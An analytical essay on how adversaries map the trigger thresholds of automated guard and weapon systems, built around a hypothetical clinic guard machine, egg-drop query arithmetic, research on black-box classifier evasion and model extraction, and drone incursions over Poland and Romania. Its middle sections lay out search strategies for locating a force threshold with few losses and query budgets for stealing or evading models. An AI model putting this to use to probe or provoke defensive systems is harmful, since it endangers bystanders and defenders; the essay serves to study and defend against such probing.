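# Probing attacks on exception rules: how adversaries find what triggers an emergency or self-defence response, and what hinders them

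## What an exception rule is and why an adversary would look for its trigger

An exception rule lets a system depart from its normal restraint when stated conditions hold, such as an attack in progress. In a well-known example from international law, the United Nations Charter forbids states to use force against each other but preserves a right of self-defence. Lawyers have argued ever since about when that right begins. In *Autonomous Weapon Systems, International Crises, and Anticipatory Self-Defense* (2020), Leys adopts the usual test for striking before an attack lands. The test, which comes from an 1842 diplomatic letter, requires a need to respond that is "instant, overwhelming" and leaves no time to deliberate.

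Soldiers follow looser exception rules. Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who led the team behind the Pentagon's first policy on autonomous weapons, gave an example in a podcast interview with 80,000 Hours. Soldiers may use force to defend themselves, but they must not start a war. Machines have also had exception rules for decades. On a US Navy warship, the crew can switch the air and missile defences to an automated mode when missiles may arrive too fast for people to handle. The defences then shoot at whatever meets the mode's criteria.

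The trigger threshold is the point at which the exception rule starts to apply, such as a certain weight on a pressure mine. Scharre (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, groups mines with toasters and old mechanical thermostats as simple threshold-based devices whose responses anyone can predict. A more complex machine also has a point at which it starts to act, but that point may depend on a calculation that even the machine's owner would struggle to write down.

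### A guard machine at a clinic

Imagine a clinic that has received threats and has put a guard machine at its entrance. The machine gives every approach a threat score from 0 to 100. A nurse arriving for her shift scores close to 0, and a man firing at the door scores close to 100. The owner keeps the threshold for using force secret; suppose it is 70. Below 70, the machine can switch on lights, speak a warning or call the police, but it never uses force. Above 70, it may use force.

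An adversary outside the gate can't see the score or the threshold of 70, so he has to infer them from what people do in front of the machine and how it responds. The word "may" makes this harder. The rule permits the machine to use force above 70 but doesn't require it, so the score could still have been above 70 when the machine doesn't use force.

He has several ways to learn more. A probe is an action whose main purpose is to see how the system responds. He might walk quickly towards the door at dusk with one hand inside his jacket, stop when the machine speaks its warning, note the distance and go home. A feint is a sham attack or approach that draws a response or misleads the defender about a real attack. For example, a van might accelerate towards the front gate and brake while somebody else tries the back door. A staged incident imitates the signs of an emergency. For example, two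 accomplices might act out a stabbing on the clinic steps with a theatre knife.

These overlap. The van is a probe as well as a feint if the driver cares more about how the machine reacts than about the back door. *Integrating Artificial Intelligence into Weapon Systems* (Feldman, Dant and Massey, 2019) compares the contest between intelligent weapons to unarmed combat, in which two fighters circle, size each other up and try to mislead each other before striking. Most of what concerns the clinic happens in this stage before the strike.

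### What a mapped threshold is good for

An adversary who has found the threshold can stay under it. Suppose he learns that following patients at arm's length, shouting at them and standing in the doorway together score about 65, which is below the threshold. He can do all three every morning, and the machine, working as designed, will not intervene. Patients stop coming, and the clinic fails at its purpose.

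The adversary can also push a situation over the threshold so that the machine does the damage. The victim might be a bystander who runs the wrong way during a staged fight, or a rival whom the adversary has lured to the gate at a dangerous moment. The incident might also damage the owner's cause, since footage of a guard machine knocking down an unarmed visitor could close a clinic faster than a blockade would.

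An estimate of the threshold is enough for either use. If the adversary knows only that it lies between 50 and 80, he can safely do harm worth 50 points, and he must stage an emergency worth 80 to be confident of crossing it. If he narrows the range to between 68 and 72, he can do harm worth 68 points unopposed, and a staged emergency worth 72 will set the machine off. Each probe that narrows the range therefore helps him. The owner cannot fix both problems by moving the threshold, because lowering it leaves less room for harassment but makes the machine easier to provoke, and raising it does the opposite.

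Feldman and colleagues describe nearly the same pair of uses in computer security. An adversary, they write, can learn which regions of a classifier (a program that sorts inputs into categories) produce false results. The adversary can then flood the system with false alarms about harmless events while dangerous ones become harder to detect. False alarms are more serious in an armed guard machine because they can injure somebody, not just waste an analyst's time.

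Who answers for that injury is unsettled. William Boothby, a former deputy director of Royal Air Force Legal Services, takes up a neighbouring question in the Lieber Institute's *When the Defender Is the Attacker and Does It Matter?* (2026). If a state seizes complete control of an enemy missile in flight and uses it to cause harm to the enemy, he finds a strong argument that this state has become the attacker. If it merely deflects the missile, the violence probably remains the act of whoever fired. Between those cases he expects it to be hard to tell attacker from victim. A staged emergency falls somewhere in that middle ground: the adversary never touched the machine, which fired under its own rule, and yet he chose the moment and perhaps the victim. (Boothby is writing about war. A clinic would normally come under ordinary criminal law, where the puzzle looks much the same.)

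### What probing is not

Probing differs from hacking, and the defences against one do little against the other. A hacker changes the program or takes over the controls. Scharre gives the example of two researchers who revealed in 2015 that they could remotely control the transmission, steering and brakes of certain cars on the road. Someone with that access has little need to learn when the car would brake by itself. The man at the clinic gate has no access at all, so even a perfectly secure network would not hinder him.

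Fooling the sensors with a disguised input is different again, because it works by making the machine wrong about what is in front of it. Jonathan Kwik's *Anti-AI Countermeasures in Warfare* describes small stickers that make a self-driving vehicle read a stop sign as a speed limit, and a patterned T-shirt that hides its wearer from a detection program as long as the pattern is in full view. A human guard would easily see the man in the T-shirt.

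A probe can succeed even when the machine makes no mistakes. If a man walks fast with a hand in his jacket, and the machine scores him at 55 and correctly does nothing, he still learns that this behaviour does not trigger a response. Better perception is the obvious defence against the T-shirt, but it does not prevent probing. It might even help the prober, since a machine's trigger is easier to find if it scores the same behaviour the same way every time. The theatre knife sits near the border between the two attacks. It is a false sign of danger, but it would also fool a human guard, so it does not depend on a quirk in the machine's vision.

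An adversary also has no need to probe for a rule that is public. If the clinic posts a notice that its machine acts only against a person with a drawn weapon, he can read the notice. If he can get a copy of the machine's software, he can experiment on that instead, at no risk and without the owner noticing. Feldman and colleagues warn that developers who adapt a publicly available model for combat will probably carry over its weak points, which anyone can look for by downloading the original. The adversary has to probe the real machine only when the rule is secret and he can't get the software. He would combine these methods where he could, starting with a guess about the rule and then approaching the machine a few times to check it.

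### Predictable weapons and those who would exploit them

Writers on autonomous weapons have worried about this for about a decade, mostly under other names. Scharre distinguishes three ways an enemy might use such a weapon for their own purposes: hacking, spoofing (sending false data) and "behavioral hacking", which exploits the system's predictable behaviour to trick it into a particular action. An adversary who maps a rule's threshold and then acts on it is using behavioral hacking.

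Scharre argues that war is unusual because a weapon operates against people who want it to fail, whereas everyone at a nuclear power plant wants the plant to run safely. He also holds that operators keep control of an autonomous system only if they can predict what it will do, including under what conditions it will fail. This creates a dilemma, because the owner needs the machine to be predictable, but Scharre writes that a system whose behaviour can be predicted is open to behavioral hacking. The way out, if there is one, is for the owner to know something the adversary does not, and a secret threshold is an attempt to give the owner that advantage.

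Scharre adds that identical machines share their weaknesses. Whatever an adversary learns at one clinic should therefore work at every clinic with the same model and settings. In the worst case he considers, an enemy uses malware or behavioral hacking to turn a whole class of weapons against their own side.

Scharre's main real-world example comes from the stock market. On 6 May 2010 the Dow Jones index lost nearly a tenth of its value within minutes. Five years later US prosecutors charged a London-based trader with using trading algorithms to manipulate the market, which Scharre classes as behavioral hacking. A senior regulator called the trader's conduct at least "significantly responsible" for an imbalance of orders that helped to bring on the crash, though Scharre also reports independent research that points to several causes at once. The episode makes it plausible that people will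 exploit automated rules for money. It is weaker evidence about guard machines, because a trader can test other algorithms all day with small orders and small losses, while a person who tests an armed machine may be hurt on the first attempt.

Scharre thinks that people are harder to trick than machines because they can depart from their instructions. His example is Stanislav Petrov, the Soviet officer whose warning system reported five incoming American missiles in September 1983. Petrov reasoned that nobody would start a nuclear war with five missiles, and he correctly reported a malfunction. Scharre says an automated system would have done whatever its programmers had told it to. Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed him for 80,000 Hours, objected that today's language models can apparently be trained to be flexibly cautious and know a good deal about the stakes. Scharre accepts that AI systems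 may come to understand the consequences of such choices as people do, but he would rather not count on it.

The objection has some merit. A guard machine that checks whether a stabbing on the steps makes sense will be harder to set off with a theatre knife. But it must still either act or hold back, so a patient adversary can still look for the boundary between the two, though that boundary will be more complicated.

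Leys considers the same danger in international crises, when two states are close to war but neither has fired. He had complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Crises* (2018) that the strategic effects of these weapons had gone largely unexamined. His later study first discusses honest mistakes, such as when an American early-warning system mistook a flock of geese for a Soviet missile launch in the 1950s. It then considers how an adversary or a third party might cause such a mistake on purpose. His example is the Harpy, an Israeli drone that searches for radar emissions and dives on their source. Leys cites a study of the 2014 Gaza war and notes that Hamas fired rockets from places such as schools to provoke return fire. He suggests that Hamas could instead put a targeting radar on a school roof, so that a Harpy would attack before Hamas had fired.

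Leys uses "spoofing" and "behavioral hacking" more or less interchangeably, but his example is behavioral hacking, because the radar on the roof would be real and the drone would identify it correctly. The example also shows that provocation isn't unique to machines, since the rockets of 2014 were meant to provoke armed forces under human command. A machine, however, responds faster, and its response may be the same every time and in every copy. The Harpy is a poor stand-in for the guard machine in one respect, because hunting radars is its ordinary job rather than an exception.

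Lennart Maschmeyer's *Subverting Skynet* (2022), a conference paper on the strategic promise of lethal autonomous weapons, uses the broader idea of subversion, which he defines as exploiting flaws in a complex system so that it behaves in unexpected ways. He argues that adversaries could use subversion to disable autonomous weapons or even turn them against their makers. Mapping a threshold can have a similar outcome, but it doesn't fit his definition well. When the harassers stay at 65, the clinic's machine has no flaw in the engineer's sense and does nothing that its designers would find unexpected. It is vulnerable because its rule has a threshold and the harassers know where it is.

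Opinion has shifted over the decade. *The Weapon that Mistook a School Bus for an Ostrich* (Amoroso, Garcia and Tamburrini, 2022) said that until recently hardly anyone had taken seriously the deliberate exploitation of AI flaws in such weapons. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the American advocacy group ARI, lists "behavioral manipulation" beside data poisoning and electronic warfare as something adversaries will do. The clinic is most concerned with how an adversary learns the rule. *Attacking Artificial Intelligence*, a Breaking Defense report from a special-operations conference, says briefly that an opponent who sees enough of an algorithm's inputs and outputs can deduce what happens in between.

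### The missing experiment

That last claim is plausible, but nobody appears to have published a test of it on a machine that protects life, such as a guard robot or a missile-defence battery. In such a test, people who did not know the machine's threshold would send a series of approaches at it and report how closely they could locate the threshold. Scharre argues from markets and accidents, Leys from a hypothetical, and Feldman and colleagues partly from network security.

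The closest evidence comes from accidents. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot battery mistook a friendly Tornado jet for an anti-radiation missile and shot it down, and Scharre notes that Patriot batteries had repeatedly "fired" on friendly aircraft in training. Things that are not attacks can therefore trigger real defensive systems. But nobody was searching for the trigger in these cases, so they are weak evidence about whether an enemy could have found it on purpose.

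The lack of public reports is weak evidence that mapping is impossible. Automated defence modes have seen little use in combat, so outsiders have had few chances to watch them. A military that had mapped its own system, or a rival's, would have good reason to keep the result secret. Mapping also faces practical obstacles. According to Feldman and colleagues, a board of officers and senior enlisted crew on ships with the Aegis combat system prepares a new set of automated behaviours before each deployment, which the captain can activate as needed. A threshold mapped last year may therefore no longer apply.

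A useful test would have to report at least how many approaches the testers needed to locate the clinic's threshold to within, say, five points, and how many of those approaches were met with force. The number of approaches is easier to estimate without a guard machine, because researchers who attack ordinary classifiers have counted their queries for years.

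## How few queries it takes to find a threshold

In the simplest version of the problem, the adversary has to find a single number. Suppose the clinic's machine uses force whenever the threat score reaches the threshold, the threshold is a whole number from 1 to 100, and the adversary can produce any score he likes. These assumptions make his task unrealistically easy, but they keep the arithmetic simple.

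An adversary looking for a threshold between 1 and 100 should start in the middle. If an approach that scores 50 meets force, the threshold is 50 or lower; otherwise it is 51 or higher. Either answer removes half of the possibilities, and the next probe can halve what remains. If the threshold is 70, he might find it by trying 50, 75, 62, 69, 72, 71 and 70. Seven probes are always enough, because seven yes-or-no answers can come out in 2^7 = 128 ways and there are only 100 possible thresholds. Six are not always enough, because 2^6 is only 64.

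A finer scale barely helps the owner as long as the adversary doesn't mind being met with force. Doubling the number of positions adds only one probe to the search, so the adversary can find a threshold among a million positions in 20 probes.

### The loss budget

Halving takes few probes, but several of them can meet force. In the run above, four of the seven did (75, 72, 71 and 70). If each of those means a broken arm or an arrest, the adversary may never finish. His loss budget is the number of probes ending in force or capture that he can withstand.

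Mathematicians know this problem as the egg-drop puzzle. Somebody has a few identical eggs and wants to find the highest floor of a building from which an egg survives the fall, in as few drops as possible. An egg that survives can be dropped again, and a broken one can't. Parks and Wills (2022), in *Two eggs any style*, give a short proof of the general answer. In the clinic's terms, an adversary with n probes and at most k losses can tell apart

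C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)

positions, where C(n,i) is the number of ways to pick i probes out of n. To see why, write each possible search as a row of n letters, with F for a probe that met force and Q for a quiet one. Two thresholds that he can tell apart must produce different rows, and no row may contain more than k Fs. (If he runs out of losses early, he stops and fills the rest of the row with Qs.) There are C(n,i) rows with exactly i Fs, and adding these up gives the formula. A well-planned search makes use of every row.

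The table applies the formula to the clinic. The last column is for an adversary who only wants to place the threshold within a five-point band, which leaves 20 positions to distinguish.

| Losses he can afford | Probes to find the exact threshold | Probes to find the five-point band |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99 | 19 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 |
| 3 | 9 | 5 |
| 4 | 8 | 5 |
| 5 or more | 7 | 5 |

An attacker who can take only one loss must start at a score of 1 and go up one point at a time, because if he skipped some scores and then met force, he couldn't go back and check them. With two losses, he can jump to 14, 27, 39, 50, 60, 69 and 77, and after the first loss go up one point at a time through the scores he skipped in the last jump. Each jump is one point shorter than the one before to offset the probe he has just used, so he never needs more than 14 probes in total.

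Halving works well because force and quiet are equally likely, so an adversary learns as much from each probe as a yes-or-no answer allows. A forceful response slows the search if he is afraid of it, because he has to choose probes that probably won't trigger it, and he learns little from an answer he could have guessed. He also needs more probes to find the threshold precisely. *An O(log N) Time Algorithm for the Generalized Egg Dropping Problem* (Papadopoulos, 2026) lists 166 drops for a building of a billion floors and five eggs, where halving, with no limit on eggs, would take 30. Harassers at a clinic don't need that much precision, though.

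Most of this protection disappears if the adversary can take two losses instead of one, because he then needs only 14 probes instead of 99. Further losses save him only a few more probes. He can also reduce the number by replacing his losses. Parks and Wills work out two such variants of the puzzle. In one, the supply of eggs returns to its original number whenever an egg survives, and in the other, each survival earns an extra egg. By their formulas, an adversary who can take two losses at the start would need 9 probes in the first case and 8 in the second. He might replace his losses by paying strangers to walk up to the door or by sending a remote-controlled dummy. The machine's restraint, which protects everyone who comes near it, can also make losses less serious for people trying to learn its threshold. If it only holds people until the police arrive, and the police let them go, an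 adversary who is caught loses an afternoon.

Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023) apply the puzzle to machine-learning security in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*. They consider filters such as those that keep sexual images off a social network. A user can upload a holiday photo with almost no consequence, but he may lose his account if the filter flags an upload. They score an attack by multiplying the number of all queries by a small weight and adding the number of flagged queries multiplied by a much larger one. At the clinic, the slow climb takes at worst 99 probes and one loss, while the strides take at worst 14 probes and two losses. By this measure, the slow climb is better only if a loss counts for more than 85 ordinary probes.

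Debenedetti and his co-authors found that existing attacks on image classifiers had at least half of their queries flagged, since nobody had designed them to avoid being flagged. Their own versions reduced flagged queries by a factor of between 1.5 and 7.3. Against a commercial detector of sexual images, their attack needed 79 flagged queries where the original had needed 172. Some versions made many more unflagged queries in exchange, in one case several hundred times as many to cut flagged queries by less than half.

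Later papers criticise this work from two sides. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) objects that unflagged queries also have a cost, and that stealthy attacks can use millions of them for every hundred flagged. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are enough to alert a defender. Both criticisms apply more strongly at the clinic gate, where a flagged query means an injured accomplice rather than a blocked upload, so even 79 would be far too many.

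### From one number to many

The attacks on image filters need far more than seven queries because an image has thousands of values that the attacker can change. A threat score also combines many measurements, such as how fast somebody is walking, how close he is and where his hands are. A classifier's decision boundary is the surface that separates the cases it treats one way from those it treats another, and a threshold is the boundary for a single measurement. If the boundary for d measurements is flat, an adversary has to find d + 1 numbers instead of one to learn all of it: a weight for each measurement and a constant that fixes where the boundary lies.

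That count appeared early in research on watermarks, the faint patterns that owners hide in pictures or films so that a device can recognise protected material. A pirate with such a device can feed it altered pictures and see whether it still finds the watermark. Linnartz and van Dijk (1998), in *Analysis of the Sensitivity Attack against Electronic Watermarks in Images*, calculated that each experiment reveals up to one bit, the answer to one yes-or-no question. They also proposed a way to reduce the leak by orders of magnitude. El Choubassi and Moulin (2005), in *New sensitivity analysis attack*, showed how to estimate the watermark itself in at most n + 1 operations, where n is the dimension of the signal. For a picture with a million values, that means about a million operations, which is impractical by hand but feasible for a computer connected to the detector.

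Also in 2005, the computer scientists Lowd and Meek asked how much of the boundary an adversary needs to know. A spammer only needs a message that gets through the filter and still sells his product, so he doesn't have to map the whole filter. Lowd and Meek therefore defined a family of classifiers as learnable, in the adversary's sense, if an efficient series of queries can find an input that gets through with little more compromise than necessary. In *Near-Optimal Evasion of Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010), which adapts their definition, a series is efficient if the number of queries grows no faster than some fixed power of the number of features and of the number of steps in a single halving search. For the harassers at the clinic, the compromise is whatever harassment they give up to stay below the threshold.

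Evading a rule can take far fewer queries than mapping it. *Query Strategies for Evading Convex-Inducing Classifiers* (2010) deals with classifiers for which the inputs on one side of the boundary form a convex region, one without dents or holes. The number of queries needed to map such a boundary can grow exponentially with the number of features, but the number needed to find one input that gets through and is close to what the adversary wanted to send does not. A complicated rule might therefore stop an adversary who wants to copy it but not one who only wants to get around it.

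In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016), Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues tried to extract models from commercial services that let customers query a trained model over the internet. They attacked only models in their own accounts. The services returned a confidence value with each answer, such as "spam, 93 per cent". For logistic regression, a common type of model, each confidence value gives one equation. A model with d inputs has d + 1 unknown numbers, so d + 1 queries are enough to find them all. Copying a model on Amazon's service that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries and 70 seconds, and cost seven cents.

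Tramèr and his co-authors then found that hiding the confidence value, so that the service returns only the label, slowed the attack but did not stop it. For two-label models with a flat boundary, Lowd and Meek's method needed about 2,050 queries on average and 5,650 at most, roughly fifty times as many as before. A method that repeatedly retrains a copy of the model and asks about the inputs the copy is least sure of reached 99 per cent agreement with the original after 827 queries.

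The clinic's machine also reveals something like a confidence value. If its lights, spoken warnings and calls to the police depend on fixed thresholds of the same score, the adversary can compare behaviours without risk by seeing which ones turn on the lights. The warnings are still worth having because they give a confused visitor the chance to stop. But they make probes that don't trigger a forceful response more informative, which weakens the protection that such a response provides.

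Recent work has extended label-only extraction to neural networks, whose boundaries consist of many flat pieces joined at angles. In *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery*, Ito, Miura and Todo (2026) used only the label returned for each query to copy small networks that they had trained to recognise handwritten digits or items of clothing. The copies agreed with the originals on more than 98 per cent of random test inputs. Copying a network with four inner layers of 16 units took about 5 billion queries, and copying one with six such layers took about 100 billion. The attack assumes that the adversary knows the network's layout and can submit any input, and that the network's calculations are done with high precision.

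A year earlier, in *Is the Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Really Polynomial?* (2025), the same three researchers disputed the claim that such attacks always need only a polynomial number of queries. A single unit that is almost always active can block the extraction. The direct remedy is to find inputs that switch that unit off, which gets exponentially harder as the network gets deeper. Since the networks they later copied are tiny by today's standards, their results suggest that someone who sees only a large network's responses has little hope of copying it exactly, but may still find out what it does in the one situation they care about.

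### What changes at the clinic gate

These query counts assume that each probe takes little effort and carries little risk, that the rule stays the same during the search, and that the prober can see the response and control the score. Researchers who attack online classifiers can usually rely on all four assumptions, but a person who walks up to a guard machine can't.

Amazon charged a hundredth of a cent per query. Suppose instead that the adversary can make only one approach a day without attracting attention. Seven probes would take him a week, 99 more than three months, the 2,050 queries of Lowd and Meek's method more than five years, and 5 billion over 13 million years. At that rate only small searches are practical, such as the search for a single threshold.

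The egg-drop puzzle assumes that an egg that survives a fall is as strong as it was before. The clinic example likewise assumes that the machine responds to the tenth approach exactly as it did to the first. That assumption fails if the machine recognises the adversary's face, or if the owner changes its settings now and then, as crews of Aegis warships do before each deployment. A week of halving may fit between two changes of the settings, but a three-month climb probably won't, so a cautious adversary who can risk only one loss is the most likely to get an outdated answer.

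Force is easy to see, but its absence is hard to interpret. Since the clinic's rule only permits force above the threshold, a machine that judges context might score a man at 74 and still hold back because a nurse is already calming him down, and he would go home believing that 74 is safe. The costly answers are now the only reliable ones. This is bad for the adversary who creeps up a point at a time, because his whole method consists of trusting quiet answers. (A machine that holds back by chance causes him a similar problem.)

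The assumption that the man controls the score fits the gate worst. An attacker at a keyboard can change one value of an image by one step and leave the rest alone. The man at the gate can walk faster, but he can't choose an exact score, such as 62, because the score also depends on the light, who else is at the door and whether somebody has just screamed across the road.

A single error early in a halving search can ruin the rest of it. Suppose the threshold is 70 and an attacker's first probe, at 50, draws no response. He then aims for 75, but the machine happens to score him at 69 and does nothing. He concludes that the threshold lies between 76 and 100, so he tries 87, 81, 78, 77 and 76. Even if he makes no further errors, the machine uses force all five times. He has taken five losses and now believes that the threshold is 76 and anything up to 75 is safe. If his friends act on this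 and harass patients at 73, the machine may use force on the friends.

An attacker can reduce random error by repeating each probe, but it takes about four repetitions to halve the typical error and about a hundred to cut it to a tenth. Near the threshold, around half of the repetitions will meet force, so each extra digit of precision uses up part of his loss budget. Repetition doesn't correct systematic errors, such as believing that a hidden hand adds 10 points when it adds 25.

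He can partly get round this by measuring in his own units instead of the machine's. He could choose one behaviour, such as a fast walk towards the door with a hand in his jacket, and vary only how close he gets. If the machine rates him as more dangerous the closer he comes, halving works as well on the distance as it would on the score. He might learn that the machine acts when he is within four metres. Tramèr and colleagues found something comparable in software. When the service converted the customer's input before passing it to the model, Lowd and Meek's method no longer worked, but the retraining method did about as well as before on the models they tried.

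The distance he finds this way holds only for that walk, at that time of day, with about that many people around, so he learns much less than he would from a threshold on the threat score. If the machine takes context into account, the four metres at dusk may be two metres at noon with a queue outside, and he can't work out one from the other. But if he plans to come at dusk, he doesn't need to know what the machine would do at noon, as long as he can bring about the same conditions again.

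### One number or many facts

An owner might therefore replace the single score with a list of facts that must all be true before the machine may use force. Ten facts, each true or false, make 1,024 combinations. If exactly one combination permits force and the adversary has no idea which, he may have to try 1,023 of them, compared with seven probes for a single score with a hundred positions.

Once the attacker has found one situation that triggers the machine, a rule based on ten facts he can switch on and off at will protects the owner little better than a score does. Suppose he has seen the machine use force when all ten facts were true, and he suspects that only some of them matter. He can stage the scene ten more times, leaving out a different fact each time. If the machine doesn't use force, the missing fact was necessary. After ten probes he knows the whole rule, and if most of the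 facts are necessary, most of those probes will not have triggered force.

Facts protect the owner if they are independent of each other and of the adversary. Ten facts from one camera are hardly independent, because two accomplices with a prop knife can make several of them true at once. The adversary would find it harder to get a nurse inside to press an alarm, a sensor in another room to register a break-in, and the person on the ground to have an appointment that morning. If he can't produce one of the necessary facts, he can't test any combination that includes it, however many times he comes back. The protection is weaker if the machine just adds the facts to a total, because he can then hold everything else constant, vary one thing, and search for a single number again.

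If force requires every fact on such a list to be true, a real victim may go without help because nobody reached the alarm. The harassers would also find it easier to avoid force, because they would only need to keep one fact false. Raising the threshold involves the same trade-off, and an owner who lets any one of several facts suffice has in effect lowered it.

Sethi, Kantardzic and colleagues (2018) add an objection from research on spam filters and similar systems in *A Dynamic-Adversarial Mining Approach to the Security of Machine Learning*. Many designers spread a classifier's decision over more features so that an attacker has to imitate all of them. They accept that this takes the attacker more effort, but argue that one who succeeds against a very strict classifier has learned to look exactly like a legitimate user, so the defender can no longer tell the two apart. They suggest hiding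 from the attacker how important some of the features are, so that the defender can still recognise him. At the clinic, a man who has learned to match an ordinary patient in every respect the machine checks would be unlikely to set it off, but he would also be hard to pick out in the waiting room.

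## Feints and staged incidents as probes

The query counts for classifiers assume that each probe returns only a yes or a no, but a staged incident can reveal more. Suppose a van accelerates towards the clinic's gate at two in the morning while an accomplice across the road holds a stopwatch. He can note when the lights come on, when the machine gives its spoken warning, how long it takes to reach the gate and whether a person comes out. From one run he can estimate how far away the machine detects a vehicle, how quickly it decides and how much it tolerates. If a delay can last anything up to about an hour and he times it to the nearest minute, it has about 60 possible values, so it could in principle give him about six bits instead of one (2^6 is 64).

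The result is also harder to interpret, because a machine that does nothing may have failed to detect the van. The run costs money, and the driver may get hurt. But he can plausibly blame failed brakes or a wrong turning, while someone who sends a filter a thousand nearly identical photographs can hardly call it an accident.

Armies have long used attacks as probes. *Russia's UAV Campaign Over Europe* (Edwards, Fox O'Loughlin and Bearn, 2026), a study for the International Institute for Strategic Studies, describes the Soviet and Russian doctrine of reconnaissance by battle. A unit attacks a defended position mainly to make the defenders open fire and bring up reserves, which reveals things its commander could not learn by watching. The study applies the idea to drone flights. Radars that switch on in response reveal their frequencies, and fighters that take off show how the defender intercepts.

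### About 20 drones over Poland

On the night of 9–10 September 2025, about 20 Russian drones flew into Poland. Polish F-16s took off, joined by Dutch F-35s and Italian early-warning aircraft, and allied jets shot down four of the drones. They had never done so before, according to the Kyiv Independent's *As Russian drone incursions escalate, NATO weighs costs of shooting back*. Four airports closed, including Warsaw Chopin. Poland asked its allies for formal consultations under Article 4 of the NATO treaty, and two days later NATO began Operation Eastern Sentry to reinforce its eastern air defences. Donald Tusk, the Polish prime minister, said Poland would shoot down whatever violated its territory and flew over it.

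Anyone who followed the news that night could have learned which allies sent aircraft, that they were willing to fire, and that most of the drones got through anyway. Someone with receivers in the right places could also have timed the take-offs and recorded the radar signals. The drones carried no crew and were cheap. The Kyiv Independent puts a Shahed-type attack drone at $35,000, so 20 would cost $700,000, and several of those sent were decoys.

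Investigators reportedly found Polish and Lithuanian SIM cards in some of the wreckage. A drone that can use the local mobile network may be able to send back data until it falls, so its operators could still get some data from a drone that is destroyed. But a mobile connection also helps a drone navigate, so the SIM cards don't show what the drones were for.

*In Russia's Long Drone Shadow* (Zvenyhorodskyi, 2026) reports that the Polish government, the European Union and ten other European countries called the incursion deliberate, while Mark Rutte, NATO's secretary general, was more cautious. Zvenyhorodskyi believes that Moscow is testing how ready European governments are to intercept drones and how well their citizens tolerate the incursions. Edwards and colleagues note that several decoys headed towards Rzeszów airport on paths that "would have allowed" Russia to probe the defences there.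 Like most of the public evidence about that night, this shows only that Russia had an opportunity to learn.

### Telling a probe from its lookalikes

A radar track that looks like a probe could have four other explanations. The drone may have strayed, or it may be a feint to divert attention from something else. Its owner may want to harass people, or to wear out the defender by forcing it to use up missiles and flying hours. The table lists what one would expect to see under each explanation.

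| Explanation | Time and place | What follows once the defender has responded |
|---|---|---|
| Accident | Near the target of a real attack, on the same night, on a course that damage or jamming could explain | No change that depends on the response |
| Diversion | Just before or during a more serious act elsewhere | It stops when the other act is over |
| Harassment | Where many people will notice | More of whatever caused the most disruption |
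| Exhaustion | Wherever the defender has to react with something expensive | It continues even when the response holds no more surprises |
| Probe | Where somebody can observe the response | The next attempt differs in some telling respect, or the attempts stop because the answer is clear |

The best sign of a probe is that the behaviour changes from one incident to the next. A drunk who stumbles into a clinic's gate every Friday will do it again after the machine guarding the gate has shouted at him. A man who walks up to the gate on Monday, runs up to it on Tuesday and runs up with a bag on Wednesday is probably looking for the threshold that triggers a response. This pattern only shows over a series of incidents, but a government usually has to comment on each one within hours.

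Mixed motives make probes harder to identify. Edwards and colleagues think that individual flights probably served several aims at once, and an attacker who mainly wants to close an airport is unlikely to ignore what he learns about its defences. Probing is especially easy to confuse with an attempt to exhaust the defender. The Kyiv Independent compares a $400,000 Sidewinder missile with the $35,000 drone, which means the defender spends about eleven times as much per shot as the attacker loses. An attacker could send drones solely to drain the defender's resources.

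*A Three Body Problem*, a Deep Cuts brief by Olga Oliker and Alexander Graef on the autumn incursions, warns that officials can mistake routine friction for a deliberate signal, a signal for escalation, or a civilian's drone for a hostile state's. Oliker and Graef worry that public attention pushes governments to act before they know what happened.

An accident can also reveal as much as a deliberate probe. If a drone strays over the border because its navigation fails, the defender's radars and fighters respond as they would to a deliberate intruder, and the drone's owner can watch. *Buzzkill*, a paper from the European Council on Foreign Relations (ECFR), a think tank, argues that Russia learns something from every incursion, whoever caused it. The same would hold at the clinic. When an ambulance driver in a hurry sets off the machine, the harassers on the opposite pavement see how it responds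 without having to test it themselves. Whether an intrusion was deliberate still matters for blame and for deciding how to answer, but it matters much less for what the defender has revealed.

### Romania begins to shoot

Romania lies across the Danube from Ukrainian ports that Russia attacks often, and it has had more incursions than any other NATO member. These incursions are the closest thing in these events to a series of queries, because the same country responded to similar acts over more than a year.

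A 2025 Romanian law allowed the armed forces to destroy intruding drones in peacetime. In September 2025, days after the Polish incident, a Russian attack drone spent nearly 50 minutes in Romanian airspace while two F-16s followed it. The defence minister said the pilots had been very close to bringing it down. The emergency authority explained that they held their fire because debris or an explosion might have hurt people on the ground. Another drone that year flew over Romania for about four hours before it crashed.

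Defence24's *Romania battles drones. Is it doing better than Poland?*, an analysis from a Polish defence outlet, attributes the incidents before 2026 to faults and mistakes but suggests that some later ones may have been tests. On 25 February a drone entered Romania, stayed for 20 minutes and returned to Ukraine. On 25 April British pilots under NATO command had permission to fire on five drones that came very close to the border, but the drones did not cross it. This is consistent with an adversary who knew the threshold, but also with drones whose targets were on the Ukrainian bank of the river. Shortly afterwards, one crashed in the Romanian city of Galați.

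On 29 May a drone hit a ten-storey block of flats in Galați and injured a 14-year-old and his mother. Two F-16s were in the air but could not fire, which the authorities attributed to operational reasons and "certain legal limitations". The practice changed in July, when Romanian pilots shot down three drones in three days from the 24th, according to the Associated Press story *Romania shoots down stray drones from Ukraine war after years of incursions* (ABC News, 2026). Romania also expelled a Russian diplomat. Radu Tudor, a Romanian military analyst, told the agency that Galați had been "a kind of psychological trigger". The Russian embassy denied that Russia had ever directed combat drones at Romanian territory.

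Romania's public law set out what its pilots were allowed to do, but anyone who relied on the text would have misjudged for months what they would do. An observer had to watch the pilots to find that out, and watch again after July 2026.

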